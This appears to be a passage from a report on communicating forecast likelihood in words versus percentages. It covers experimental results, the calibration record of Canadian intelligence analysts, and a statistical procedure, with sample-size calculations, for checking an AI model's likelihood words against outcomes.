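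If numbers had any effect, they made people more cautious. Support among the online participants fell by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. In the main group of 208 officials, it fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The other 199 officials saw one version of the hostage case, and their support averaged 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words. Those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for further information. These results contradict the fear that percentages encourage people to take risks, though caution isn't always the better choice.

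When people made their own estimates, they were less accurate in numbers than in words. On 35 questions, most of them factual, officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven terms. The gap was 11% among online participants. People who used percentages also gave more extreme answers. Among the officials, their answers averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words.

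The size of this gap is uncertain because scoring a word requires guessing what the person meant. Using meanings from earlier surveys reduced the gap to 6% for officials and 4% for online participants. Participants who scored better than the median showed no significant difference.

Language models showed a similar pattern in tests by Wang, Lam and colleagues, where correcting the numbers removed the advantage of phrases. If a model's numbers are too extreme, its developer can therefore show readers corrected numbers.

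### The record of human analysts

The best evidence on professional intelligence forecasts comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts assigned probabilities in internal versions of their reports, but the finished reports omitted them.

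The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.94, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. They were underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. To correct this, Mandel and Barnes used a formula equivalent to Platt scaling with no shift. The best slope was 2.2, close to the 2.27 that would have worked best for Bridgewater's AI system. This correction reduced the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 points to 4.2, although they fitted and tested it on the same forecasts.

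The analysts' Brier score of 0.074 can't be fairly compared with the models' scores in the earlier tests, which are mostly worse, because the analysts were not answering a fixed set of questions and some of their judgments may have been easy. Mandel and Barnes also had to exclude many forecasts. About 20% of those with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, and others used words such as "could" that were too vague to convert. Counting the vague forecasts as 50% would raise the Brier score to 0.097, which is still good.

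A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), converted 2,013 forecasts from words into numbers and found that they were also well calibrated but underconfident.

Tournament volunteers erred slightly in the other direction. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that the volunteers were overconfident by about 3%, and that training and teamwork reduced this to 1%.

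### Checking a model word by word

An agency can check a model's likelihood words in much the same way:

1. For each forecast, record the word, the unrounded probability and the rule for deciding the outcome.
2. Once the outcomes are known, calculate the share of events that happened for each word.
3. Compare that share with the word's official range and with the average probability the model gave when it used the word.

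The last comparison matters because a word can be accurate even when the numbers behind it are miscalibrated. Suppose a model's "likely" forecasts average 60%, but 78% of the events happen. That frequency is within the word's range of 55% to 80%, but the numbers are on average 18 points too low.

Suppose the model calls 100 independent events "likely" and their true rate is 70%. The standard error of the observed share is

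√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046

or 4.6 points. Two standard errors on either side give 61% to 79%, just inside the official range. With only 30 events, the interval would be 53% to 87%, too wide to distinguish "likely" from "very likely".

The number needed depends on the width of the range. If a word's true rate p is at the midpoint of its range and the nearest edge is a distance d away, two standard errors fit within the range when

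n = 4p(1 − p) / d²

| US term | Distance to edge | Resolved judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, or likely | 12.5 points | 57 each |
| Very unlikely, or very likely | 7.5 points | 78 each |
| Almost no chance, or almost certain | 2 points | 291 each |
| Roughly even chance | 5 points | 400 |

Checking all seven levels would take about 1,250 judgments, and more if the true rates are close to the edges. If a fifth of outcomes are ambiguous, as in the Canadian study, the agency would need to record 125 forecasts to get 100 usable ones. Related events provide much less evidence than independent ones. If all 100 "likely" forecasts concern one war and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 4.6 percentage points to about 15.

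A one-sided test needs fewer cases for rare events. If none of 59 independent "almost no chance" events happen, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

Pooling opposite terms also increases the sample, since an "unlikely" ceasefire is a "likely" failure to reach one. But pooling can hide a bias towards "yes". If the midpoints are 67.5% for "likely" and 32.5% for "unlikely", and 60% of "likely" events and 25% of "unlikely" ones happen, the model's probabilities are too high in both groups. Reversing the "unlikely" forecasts turns 25% into 75%, and with equal numbers of each, the pooled average is 67.5%, which matches the midpoint for "likely".

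The agency can also test whether the numbers behind a word are more informative than the word alone. Suppose it has 50 "likely" forecasts at 57% and 50 at 78%. If both sets are calibrated, events in the second set should happen 21 percentage points more often on average, with a standard error of about nine points. A difference that large would be good evidence that readers should see the number. If events in both sets happened equally often, the word alone might be just as informative.
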